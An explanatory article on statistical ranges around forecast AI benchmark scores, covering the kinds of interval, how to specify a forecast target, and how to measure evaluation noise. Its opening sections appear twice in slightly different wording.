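# Tolerance ranges and statistical uncertainty in forecasts of AI benchmark scores

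## What a range around a forecast benchmark score means

A forecast of a benchmark score is a prediction of how well an AI model will do on a standard test, and forecasters often make it before the model exists. The prediction itself is a single number, say 70%. The forecast range is the interval that goes with that number, together with the probability that the result will fall inside it, for example 67% to 73% with 95% probability. (Some writers call this a tolerance range. The statistician's tolerance interval, defined below, is something else.)

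A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. A training run produces the model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts its training data well. Chance affects the run, mainly through the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. A number called the random seed fixes all the random choices, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce slightly different models. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in the run. The architecture is the design of the network, including the kinds of layers, how they connect, and how much of the network works on each piece of text. How much is used varies a lot between models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, lists a model with 1.6 trillion parameters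 that activates only 49 billion at a time.

Many forecasts use a scaling law, an empirical curve that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. The error is usually the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. A common form of the curve is $L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is training compute, $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the forecaster estimates. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the loss above $E$. A lab trains a handful of small models, fits the curve to their losses, and extends it to the large model's compute budget to predict its loss. A second curve, fitted to models with known losses and scores, converts that loss into a benchmark score. Some forecasters skip the loss and fit scores to compute directly. Either method produces a single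 predicted score without a range.

### Three intervals from the same five runs

Suppose a lab trains a small model five times, changing only the seed, and the five versions score 68.6, 69.8, 70.0, 70.2 and 71.4% on a benchmark. The mean is 70% and the standard deviation is 1 point. Three ranges around that mean are correct at the 95% level, and the widest is about four times as wide as the narrowest, because each is a range for a different thing.

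| Interval | What it should contain | Formula | Five runs | Twenty runs, same standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | The average score over all possible runs of this recipe | $\bar{x} \pm t\,s/\sqrt{n}$ | ±1.2 | ±0.5 |
| Prediction interval | The score of the next run | $\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$ | ±3.0 | ±2.1 |
| Tolerance interval | At least 95% of all future runs | $\bar{x} \pm k\,s$ | ±5.1 | ±2.8 |

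Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the runs, $s$ is their standard deviation and $n$ is the number of runs. The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the true spread from a few runs. For five runs and 95% confidence, $t$ is 2.776.

The confidence interval is then 2.776 × 1/√5, or ±1.24 points. It is a range for the average score over every seed the lab might have used, a fixed quantity that nobody can observe directly, and it shrinks towards zero width as the number of runs grows. The prediction interval doesn't shrink to zero, because the next run's score varies randomly however many runs came before it. Its half-width approaches 1.96 standard deviations as runs are added. Luko and Brown (2024), two statisticians writing for the standards body ASTM, note that under the usual normal assumption a prediction interval is always wider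 than a confidence interval from the same data at the same confidence level.

The width of the range depends on whether "the score" in a forecast means one run or an average of several. NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a reference page from the US standards institute, gives a more general formula, with $\sqrt{1/n + 1/m}$ in place of $\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$, where $m$ is the number of new runs averaged. One new run gives ±3.04. If the lab promised to train three new models and report their mean, the range would narrow to ±2.0.

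The tolerance interval is the strongest claim, since it has to contain nearly all future runs at once. *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package* defines it as the mean plus or minus $k$ standard deviations, where $k$ depends on the number of runs, the share of future runs the interval should contain, and the confidence level. The table in GlobalSpec's *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* lists a $k$ of 5.079 for five observations, a 95% share and 95% confidence, which gives ±5.08 points here. $k$ is this large mostly because five runs can land close together by luck, which makes the measured standard deviation too small. With 95% confidence, the true standard deviation is less than 2.37 times the measured one. A normal distribution has 95% of its values within 1.96 true standard deviations of the mean, and 1.96 × 2.37 is 4.65. Uncertainty about the mean multiplies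 this by √1.2, which gives 5.09, close to the exact figure in the table.

The prediction interval is the right range for a forecast of one model's score, because the lab will train the large model once, test it, and get one score to compare with the forecast. The confidence interval is useful for questions about averages, such as whether one recipe beats another on average. The tolerance interval is for guarantees about a long series of models from one recipe, which few forecasters need to give. Reporting the confidence interval as a forecast range is a serious mistake because it is too narrow. For example, a 95% confidence interval of ±1.2 points around the mean of five runs contains the sixth run only about 68% of the time.

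*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier scaling-law methods as giving only point predictions, without intervals, and builds prediction intervals for untested models. Its example uses the scores of the Qwen 2 models with fewer than 8 billion parameters to compute an interval for another Qwen 2 model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

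All of these formulas, including the one behind the ±3.0, assume that scores follow a normal distribution, at least roughly. NIST describes the prediction interval as fairly robust to departures from normality unless the departure is severe or the sample is small, and five runs is a small sample. Without the assumption, the range from the lowest score to the highest, 68.6 to 71.4%, has a 4/6 (67%) probability of containing a sixth run's score. Luko and Brown calculate that a 95% interval of this kind needs 39 observations. Nobody trains a large model 39 times for this purpose, so in practice forecasters rely on the normal assumption and should state it.

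A range's width can only be interpreted if its probability is also stated. From the same five runs, an 80% prediction interval is ±1.7 points and a 95% one is ±3.0. Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, observes that when AI labs draw error bars on measured scores at all, they nearly always show one standard error either way, or about 68% confidence, and that most of the bars aren't clearly labelled. The data company Scale AI describes the bars on its leaderboard only as a "range". A reader who mistakes a one-standard-error bar for a 95% interval will think the measurement is about twice as precise as it is, and the same would happen with an unlabelled forecast.

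### Fixing the forecast target

Before doing any of this arithmetic, the forecaster has to define the forecast target, which is the exact number the forecast is about. The definition includes the benchmark version, the model, the test setup and the way of averaging. These choices can move a score by far more than the ±3 points in the example, and two people who leave them open can both claim to have been right.

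The error in a forecast can depend on which version of the benchmark is used. SWE-Bench Pro asks a model to fix problems in real software repositories, and the original test environment included each repository's history, where a model could sometimes find the official fix. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) removed that history and restricted network access, but left the tasks and grading unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, at its "xhigh" effort setting, fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models they tested scored lower on the corrected version at their highest effort setting. If a forecast had given GPT-5.6-sol 70% on "SWE-Bench Pro" at "xhigh" without naming the version, it would have been about 7 points too low for the original and 11 points too high for the corrected one.

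Tools matter about as much. An agent benchmark tests a model together with its harness (also called a scaffold), the software that feeds the model its context, runs its tool calls and decides when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the harness changed but the model stayed the same. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. On a small version of another coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. These figures come from public leaderboards, not matched experiments, so the harness may not account for the whole difference, but gaps this large are hard to explain any other way. The effect varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how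 far different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models, and found reliability of 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web (with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58). A forecaster can perhaps worry less about the harness on CORE-Bench Hard, but a forecast for OnlineMind2Web is close to meaningless unless it names one.

Reasoning effort is a setting on most recent models that controls how much they compute before answering. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports scores of 71.2%, 87.4% and 88.1% at three levels of effort for the smaller of its two models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that a single finished model rose from 25.3% to 65.6% as effort increased. More effort doesn't always raise the score. When Sun and colleagues moved GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra-high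 effort on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the number of solved tasks fell from 76 to 73 out of 89, though they ran each task only once per setting, so the drop may be chance. A forecast should name the effort setting and any token limit. "Maximum effort" is too vague on its own, because developers define the levels differently and add new ones.

The meaning of a score depends on how many attempts the model gets and how they are counted. Under mean@k, the model answers each question k times and the score is the average share of correct answers. Under pass@k, a question counts as solved if any of the k answers is correct. A question that a model gets right half the time counts, on average, as 0.5 of a solved question under mean@4 and 0.94 under pass@4. Retries can also raise a score. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol solved 88.6% of Terminal-Bench tasks when it started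 at the lowest effort and tried again at the highest after a failed check, compared with 83.0% with a single attempt at the highest effort.

Prompts need the same care, since even a single developer isn't always consistent. For mathematics, *DeepSeek-V4* uses one short instruction in most settings and a different one, which demands a rigorous proof, for its larger model at maximum effort. Prompts also differ between base models, which have only learned to predict text, and post-trained models, which have been trained further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Developers typically show a base model a few solved examples first. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the number of examples ranges from none on the coding test HumanEval to 25 on a test of factual recall. The distinction matters especially for forecasts from scaling laws, because the curve is often fitted to small base models, while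 people care about the post-trained model's score.

A usable target for a coding forecast might be the post-trained model's average score across all tasks in the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. The model would run in the mini-swe-agent harness with the developers' default prompt, at the highest effort setting on the day of release. It would get one attempt per task, and crashed runs would count as failures. The target needs a rule for crashed runs because calls to a model sometimes fail. DeepSeek, for example, left some competitors' entries blank in its V4 report because their services were too busy to respond.

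I wouldn't widen the range to cover details the forecast leaves open. On the evidence above, a range wide enough for either harness or either version of the benchmark would be tens of points across, and most of that width would come from details the forecaster could have specified in one sentence.

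## What a range around a forecast benchmark score means

A forecast of a benchmark score is a prediction of how well an AI model will do on a standard test, and forecasters often make it before the model exists. The prediction itself is a single number, say 70%. The forecast range is the interval that goes with that number, together with the probability that the result will fall inside it, for example 67% to 73% with 95% probability. (Some writers call this a tolerance range. The statistician's tolerance interval, defined below, is something else.)

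A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. A training run produces the model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts its training data well. The run involves chance, mainly in the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. One number, the random seed, fixes all of those choices, so two runs with the same recipe and different seeds produce slightly different models. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in the run. The architecture is the design of the network, including the kinds of layers it has, how they connect, and how much of the network is used for each piece of text. That amount varies a lot between models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, lists a model with 1.6 trillion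 parameters that activates only 49 billion of them at a time.

Many forecasts use a scaling law, an empirical curve that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. The error is usually the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. A common form of the curve is $L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is training compute, $E$ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the forecaster estimates. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the loss above the floor. A lab trains a few small models, fits the curve to their losses, and extends it to the large model's training compute to predict its loss. A second curve, fitted to models with known losses and scores, converts that loss into a benchmark score. Some forecasters skip the loss and fit scores to compute directly. Either method produces a single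 predicted score, without a range around it.

### Three intervals from the same five runs

Suppose a lab trains one small model five times, changing only the seed, and the versions score 68.6, 69.8, 70.0, 70.2 and 71.4% on a benchmark. The mean is 70% and the standard deviation is 1 point. Three ranges around that mean are all correct at the 95% level, but the widest is about four times as wide as the narrowest because each describes something different.

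| Interval | What it should contain | Formula | Five runs | Twenty runs, same standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | The average score over all possible runs of this recipe | $\bar{x} \pm t\,s/\sqrt{n}$ | ±1.2 | ±0.5 |
| Prediction interval | The score of the next run | $\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$ | ±3.0 | ±2.1 |
| Tolerance interval | At least 95% of all future runs | $\bar{x} \pm k\,s$ | ±5.1 | ±2.8 |

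Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean score across the runs, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $n$ is the number of runs. The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t distribution because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the true spread. For five runs and 95% confidence, $t$ is 2.776.

The confidence interval is then 2.776 × 1/√5, or ±1.24 points. It estimates a fixed quantity, the average score over every seed the lab might have used, and its width shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows. The prediction interval is for the score of the next run, which varies by chance however many runs came before, so its half-width approaches 1.96 standard deviations instead of zero. The statisticians Luko and Brown (2024), writing for the standards body ASTM, note that under the usual normal assumption a prediction interval is always wider than a confidence interval from the same data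 at the same confidence level.

*Prediction Limits*, a reference page from the US standards institute NIST, gives a more general formula, which replaces $\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$ with $\sqrt{1/n + 1/m}$, where $m$ is the number of new runs to be averaged. For one new run, the range is ±3.04. If the lab trained three new models and reported their mean, the range would narrow to ±2.0.

The tolerance interval makes the strongest claim, since it has to hold nearly all future runs at once. *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package* defines it as the mean plus or minus $k$ standard deviations, where $k$ depends on the number of runs, the share of future runs the interval should hold, and the confidence. A table in GlobalSpec's *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives $k$ as 5.079 for five observations, a 95% share and 95% confidence, which makes the interval ±5.08 points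 here. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the standard deviation, because five runs can land close together by luck. With 95% confidence, the true standard deviation is less than 2.37 times the measured one. A normal distribution has 95% of its values within 1.96 true standard deviations of the mean, and 1.96 × 2.37 is 4.65. Uncertainty about the mean multiplies this by √1.2, which gives 5.09, close to the table's 5.079.

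The right range for a forecast of one model is the prediction interval, because the lab will train the large model once, test it and get one score to compare with the forecast. The confidence interval is useful for deciding things such as whether one recipe beats another on average. The tolerance interval is useful for a guarantee about a long series of models from one recipe, which few forecasters need to give. Reporting the confidence interval as a forecast range is a serious mistake, because a 95% confidence interval of ±1.2 points around the mean of five runs contains the sixth run only about 68% of the time.

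Forecasts from scaling laws have often come without an interval. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier methods as giving only point predictions, and builds prediction intervals for untested models. In its example, it uses the scores of Qwen 2 models with fewer than 8 billion parameters to build an interval for another Qwen 2 model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

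The ±3.0 should be treated with caution because all of these formulas assume that scores roughly follow a normal distribution. NIST describes the prediction interval as fairly robust to departures from normality, except when the departure is severe or the sample is small, and five runs is a small sample. Without the assumption, the range from the lowest score to the highest, 68.6% to 71.4%, has only a 4/6, or 67%, chance of containing a sixth run's score. Luko and Brown put the number of observations needed for a 95% interval of this kind at 39. Hardly anyone will train 39 copies of a large model, so in practice forecasters rely on the normal assumption and should say so.

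The width of a range also can't be interpreted without its probability. From the same five runs, an 80% prediction interval is ±1.7 points and a 95% one is ±3.0. Published error bars on measured scores often leave the probability out. Arawjo observes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when AI labs draw error bars, they nearly always draw one standard error either way, which corresponds to about 68% confidence, and most of the bars have no clear label. The data company Scale AI describes the bars on its leaderboard only as a "range". A reader who mistakes a one-standard-error bar for a 95% interval will think the measurement is about twice as precise as it is, and readers can misread an unlabelled forecast range in the same way.

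### Fixing the forecast target

Before doing this arithmetic, the forecaster has to define the forecast target, which is the exact score being predicted. This means specifying the benchmark version, the model, the test setup and the way of averaging. These choices can move a score by far more than the ±3 points in the example, and two people who leave them open can both claim to have been right.

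How far a forecast misses can depend on which version of the benchmark is used. SWE-Bench Pro tests whether a model can fix problems in real software repositories, and the original test environment included each repository's history, where a model could sometimes find the official fix. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) removed that history and restricted network access but left the tasks and grading unchanged. At its "xhigh" effort setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models in the study scored lower on the corrected version at their highest setting. A forecast of 70% for GPT-5.6-sol "on SWE-Bench Pro" would have been about 7 points too low for the original version and about 11 points too high for the corrected one.

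Tools can matter as much. An agent benchmark tests a model together with its harness (also called a scaffold), the software that supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and determines when it stops. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected cases of the same model running in different harnesses in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, a standardized harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. On a small version of another coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. These figures come from public leaderboards rather than matched experiments, so the harness may not account for the whole difference, though a 34-point gap is hard to explain any other way.

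The effect varies by benchmark, though. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models rank under different scaffolds, and found a reliability of 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web (with a very wide interval, from almost 0 to 0.58). A forecaster predicting which model will score highest on CORE-Bench Hard can perhaps leave the scaffold unspecified, but the same kind of forecast for OnlineMind2Web is of little use without a named scaffold.

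Reasoning effort is a setting on many recent models that controls how much they compute before answering. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the smaller of its two models scored 71.2%, 87.4% and 88.1% at three levels of effort on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the same trained model went from 25.3% to 65.6% on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as effort rose. More effort doesn't always help. When Sun and colleagues moved GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, it solved 73 of the 89 tasks, down from 76. They ran each task once per setting, so the drop may be due to chance. Developers also define effort levels differently, so a forecast should name the exact setting and any token limit.

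The number of attempts changes the meaning of the score. Under mean@k, the model answers each question k times and the score is the average share of correct answers. Under pass@k, a question counts as solved if any of the k answers is correct. If a model gets a question right half the time, that question counts on average as 0.5 solved under mean@4 and 0.94 under pass@4. Retries have a similar effect. GPT-5.6-sol solved 83.0% of Terminal-Bench tasks with a single attempt at the highest effort. It solved 88.6% when Sun and colleagues started it at the lowest effort and let it try again at the highest after a failed check.

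Prompts need the same care, since even a single developer may use several. For mathematics, *DeepSeek-V4* uses one short instruction for most settings and a different one, which requires a rigorous proof, for the larger model at maximum effort. Prompts also differ between base models, which have only learned to predict text, and post-trained models, which have had further training to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Developers often show a base model a few solved examples first; in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* the number ranges from zero on the coding test HumanEval to 25 on a test of factual recall. Forecasts from scaling laws are especially vulnerable to this difference in prompts, because the small models used to fit the curve may be base models while the score people care about is the post-trained model's.

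A usable target for a coding forecast might read: the post-trained model, on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, in the mini-swe-agent harness with its default prompt, at the highest effort setting on the day of release, one attempt per task, averaged over all tasks, with a crashed run counting as a failure. (Failed calls do happen. DeepSeek left some competitors' entries blank in its V4 report because their services were too busy to respond.)

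A forecast that specifies the test setup can have a narrower range than one that covers several setups. A range covering GPT-5.6-sol's scores on both versions of SWE-Bench Pro would have to be 18 points wide before accounting for any real uncertainty, and the forecaster could avoid that extra width by stating which version the forecast is for. When the forecaster can't know the setup, perhaps because another company will run the test, two forecasts for the two most likely setups are more useful than one forecast with a very wide range.

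### Where the error comes from

With the target fixed, four things can still separate the forecast from the result:

- Evaluation noise is variation in the measured score of one finished model, which comes from chance in its answers and also, if the questions stand for a larger pool as they do for Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, from the luck of which questions are on the test.
- Run-to-run variation is the difference in score between models that share a recipe and differ only in their random seeds.
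- Extrapolation error is the gap between a fitted curve or trend and the truth beyond the data behind the fit.
- The architecture effect is how far models of one architecture score above or below what their compute and data would predict.

The five-run example covers only part of this list. Its standard deviation of 1 point includes both run-to-run variation and chance in the models' answers, so a forecaster who adds that chance as a separate item counts it twice. It doesn't include uncertainty from extrapolation or architecture, because the sixth run has the same size and design as the first five. The ±3.0 is therefore a range for another copy of a model the lab already has. A forecast for a model with a hundred times the compute needs a wider range, and training more small copies won't show how much wider.

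The architecture effect is the hardest of the four to isolate, because a new design usually comes with other changes. The base model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* activates at most 16 billion parameters, against 49 billion for the older and larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It scores slightly higher on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, at 74.1% against 73.5%, but lower on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, at 42.3% against 55.2%. DeepSeek also changed its training data between the two models and gives the data part of the credit, so we can't tell from these scores alone how much of either gap comes from the architecture.

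### Coverage, and why width matters too

Coverage is the share of results that fall inside ranges of a given nominal level. If a forecaster issues a hundred 95% ranges and about 95 of the results fall inside, the coverage is right. If only 70 do, the ranges were too narrow, however they were calculated. Coverage describes a method or a track record, not a single forecast. A good 95% range misses one time in twenty, so one miss is weak evidence against it, and one hit is even weaker evidence in its favour.

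A forecaster can also get good coverage without giving any useful information. A range from 0% to 100% contains every possible score, so a forecaster who gave that range for nineteen benchmarks and a range certain to miss for the twentieth would achieve exactly 95% coverage. For this reason, *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of how well language models forecast quantities, evaluates prediction intervals on their sharpness, meaning how narrow they are, as well as on their coverage.

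How narrow a range has to be depends on the decision it will inform. Zhang and colleagues report that the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the SEAL harness. A forecast of 44% ± 15 percentage points for the next model would very probably have been correct, but the range would have included scores well above and well below those of all six.

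## Measuring the noise in a benchmark score

Evaluation noise is the easiest of the four errors to measure, because measuring it requires only a finished model and the benchmark. Much of current practice goes back to Miller, who treated benchmarks as experiments and applied the statistical methods that other sciences use.

The starting point is the standard error, which is the standard deviation a score would have over many repetitions of the same measurement. Score each question 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. If the model gets a share $p$ right, the variance of a single question's score is $p - p^2$, or $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent questions divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error of the whole score is

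$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 70% on 198 questions (the size of GPQA Diamond) has a standard error of √(0.21/198), or 3.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% range of ±6.4 points. Halving that range would take four times as many questions. When questions carry partial credit, the sample variance of the question scores should replace $p(1-p)$. Miller points out that Meta's Llama 3 report used $p(1-p)$ for fractional scores too, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

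Most forecasts shouldn't use the ±6.4, though. It covers two kinds of luck, and usually only one of them can affect the result.

### Luck in the questions and luck in the answers

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Let $x_i$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly. The variance then splits into two parts:

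$$\text{Var}(s) = \text{Var}(x) + \text{E}[x(1-x)]$$

The first part, which comes from differences between questions, matters because another set of questions from the same source would have had a different mix of easy and hard ones. The second part, answering noise, is zero for a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and peaks at 0.25 for a question it gets right half the time.

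Suppose the model that scored 70% always solves 54% of the questions, never solves 14%, and gets the other 32% right half the time. The variance from answering noise is then 0.32 × 0.25, or 0.08, which leaves 0.13 of the total 0.21 for differences between questions. Asking each question $K$ times and averaging divides the 0.08 by $K$ but leaves the 0.13 unchanged, because the questions are the same.

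| Attempts per question | Standard error on these 198 questions | 95% range | Standard error for questions of this kind | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | ±3.9 | 3.3 | ±6.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | ±2.8 | 2.9 | ±5.7 |
| 4 | 1.0 | ±2.0 | 2.8 | ±5.4 |
| 8 | 0.7 | ±1.4 | 2.7 | ±5.2 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | ±5.0 |

With eight attempts, the range on the fixed set shrinks by almost two thirds, but the range for questions of this kind shrinks by less than a fifth. Repeating questions helps more when the model's answers are less consistent. In Miller's example, where the $x_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, four attempts halve the total variance, and more attempts can remove at most two thirds of the original variance.

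A single attempt per question gives the total of 0.21 but not the split. With $K$ attempts, the forecaster can estimate the answering noise on each question as $\hat{x}_i(1-\hat{x}_i)\,K/(K-1)$, where $\hat{x}_i$ is the share of attempts that were right, and then average over the questions. A more obvious method is to run the whole benchmark $K$ times and take the standard deviation of the $K$ scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated both methods with 100 coin-flip questions and five runs, and found that the variance of the whole-run estimate was about 500 times as large. Coin flips are a favourable case, but the reason is general: the whole-run method has five numbers to work with, and the question-level method has 500. (It does assume that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next, which fails when comparing models from different training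 runs, since a new seed can shift many questions together.)

The variance between questions also needs a correction, because the spread of the $\hat{x}_i$ includes leftover answering noise. The forecaster has to subtract the answering noise divided by $K$. Adding more questions doesn't remove this noise. When Wang compared pairs of models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, using five answers per question, leaving out the correction gave a 70% error in the variance between questions even with 2,000 resampled questions.

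A forecaster can't measure the answering noise of a model that doesn't exist yet, but can estimate it from similar models with similar scores. If that isn't possible, Wang's theoretical model gives a reasonable default. It assumes that the $x_i$ follow a Beta($p$, $1-p$) distribution, which puts most questions near 0 or 1 and makes answering noise exactly half of $p(1-p)$. At 70% that is 0.105, or a standard error of 2.3 points for one attempt at 198 questions. Answering noise can never exceed $p(1-p)$, so ±6.4 points is also the widest this part of the range could be.

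### The part that belongs in a forecast

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider universe of similar questions. If the forecast target is a score on a fixed benchmark, the future model will take the same 198 questions as earlier models, so only answering noise will make its measured score vary. The second column of the table applies in this case, and a forecaster who uses the fourth overstates the uncertainty by several points.

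Wang criticizes the Terminal-Bench paper for basing its confidence intervals on answering noise alone. Wang argues that people rarely care about the particular questions in a benchmark, only about the ability behind the score, and that a model can look better than it is because the questions happened to suit it. This is right for claims about ability, but a forecast of a published score resolves on the model's score on those particular questions.

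Luck in the choice of questions also largely cancels out when a forecaster works from past scores on the same benchmark. If the 198 questions happen to be a bit easy, they were easy for the earlier models too, and the fitted curve already includes the effect. The cancellation isn't perfect, because different questions are hard for different models. But those differences show up in the scatter of the earlier models' scores around the curve, so a forecaster who measures that scatter would count them twice by adding a separate allowance for question sampling.

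Question sampling does matter when the questions will change. The AIME, a mathematics contest that developers often use as a benchmark, has new problems every year and only 15 per paper. For a model with the variances above, the standard error on a future paper is √(0.21/15), or 11.8 points, with one attempt per problem. Eight attempts per problem reduce it only to 9.7 points. With eight attempts, a forecast for next year's paper needs a tolerance of about ±19 points, even if the forecaster knows the model's ability exactly.

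Two benchmarks with the same score can need different ranges. In NIST's summary of the report by Keller and colleagues, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks: solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. The logic task would therefore need the wider range if the set of questions were fixed.

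### Related questions and paired models

Both formulas assume independent questions, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into ten languages. Getting one right then makes the others more likely to be right, and 2,500 questions carry less information than 2,500 separate ones would. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

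where $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$ and $\bar{s}$ is the overall average. The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them, so the result is large when scores within a group rise and fall together. If they are always identical, each group counts as one question. On real results from Anthropic models, Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test, and by 1.88 on the multilingual mathematics test MGSM, but only by 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

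Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well a forecaster can predict this effect using GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. The standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 points when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, but its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

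The textbook correction multiplies the ordinary standard error by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$, where $m$ is the number of questions per source and $\rho$ is the correlation between questions from the same source. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74 from separate pilot questions, which gives a factor of 2.77 for ten variants per source. This raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. Widening the intervals this way brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic, but for pass@16, coverage on the ten templates reached only 76%.

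Coding tasks are much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 software repositories, Qiu found a typical $\rho$ of about 0.03. Scores on forty tasks from two repositories had a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for forty tasks chosen at random. With so few repositories, resampling whole repositories (a common alternative to the formula) gave intervals with only 53% coverage. The results of ten randomly chosen systems predicted the typical effect among 119 others to within about 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. A forecaster can therefore estimate this effect from public results before the new model exists.

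All of this noise comes from the choice of questions, so it doesn't widen the range around a forecast for a full, fixed benchmark. It matters when a lab tests its models on a subset of the questions to save money and then forecasts the full score.

Some forecasts are about a difference, such as whether a new model will beat an old one by 3 points. When both models take the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the question-by-question differences. Because models tend to find the same questions hard, much of the variation in difficulty cancels:

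$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B) = \frac{\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n}$$

If two models each have the variances in the running example, and their $x_i$ have a correlation of 0.5, pairing lowers the standard error of the difference from 4.6 points to 3.8. Making eight attempts per question lowers it further, to 2.8. In a similar example from Miller, with 198 questions and less consistent models, making ten attempts per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference a test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

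When the question set is fixed, pairing does not reduce the standard error, because the error never included variation between questions. The two models' answering noise is independent, so their variances add. If each model attempts each question once, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 2.0, or 2.8 points.

### Small benchmarks

Converting a standard error into a 95% range relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations is roughly normal. Many newer benchmarks have too few questions for this approximation to hold. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100%, generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true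 accuracy.

With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time. This modest shortfall becomes much larger on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also contained the true score too rarely. The usual formula fails completely for scores of 0% or 100%. For example, a model that gets all 15 AIME problems right has an estimated variance of zero, so its interval is 100% ± 0.

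Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements for a single model. One is the Wilson interval, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed score and $z$ is 1.96 for 95%:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \pm \frac{\frac{z}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{4n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2}$$

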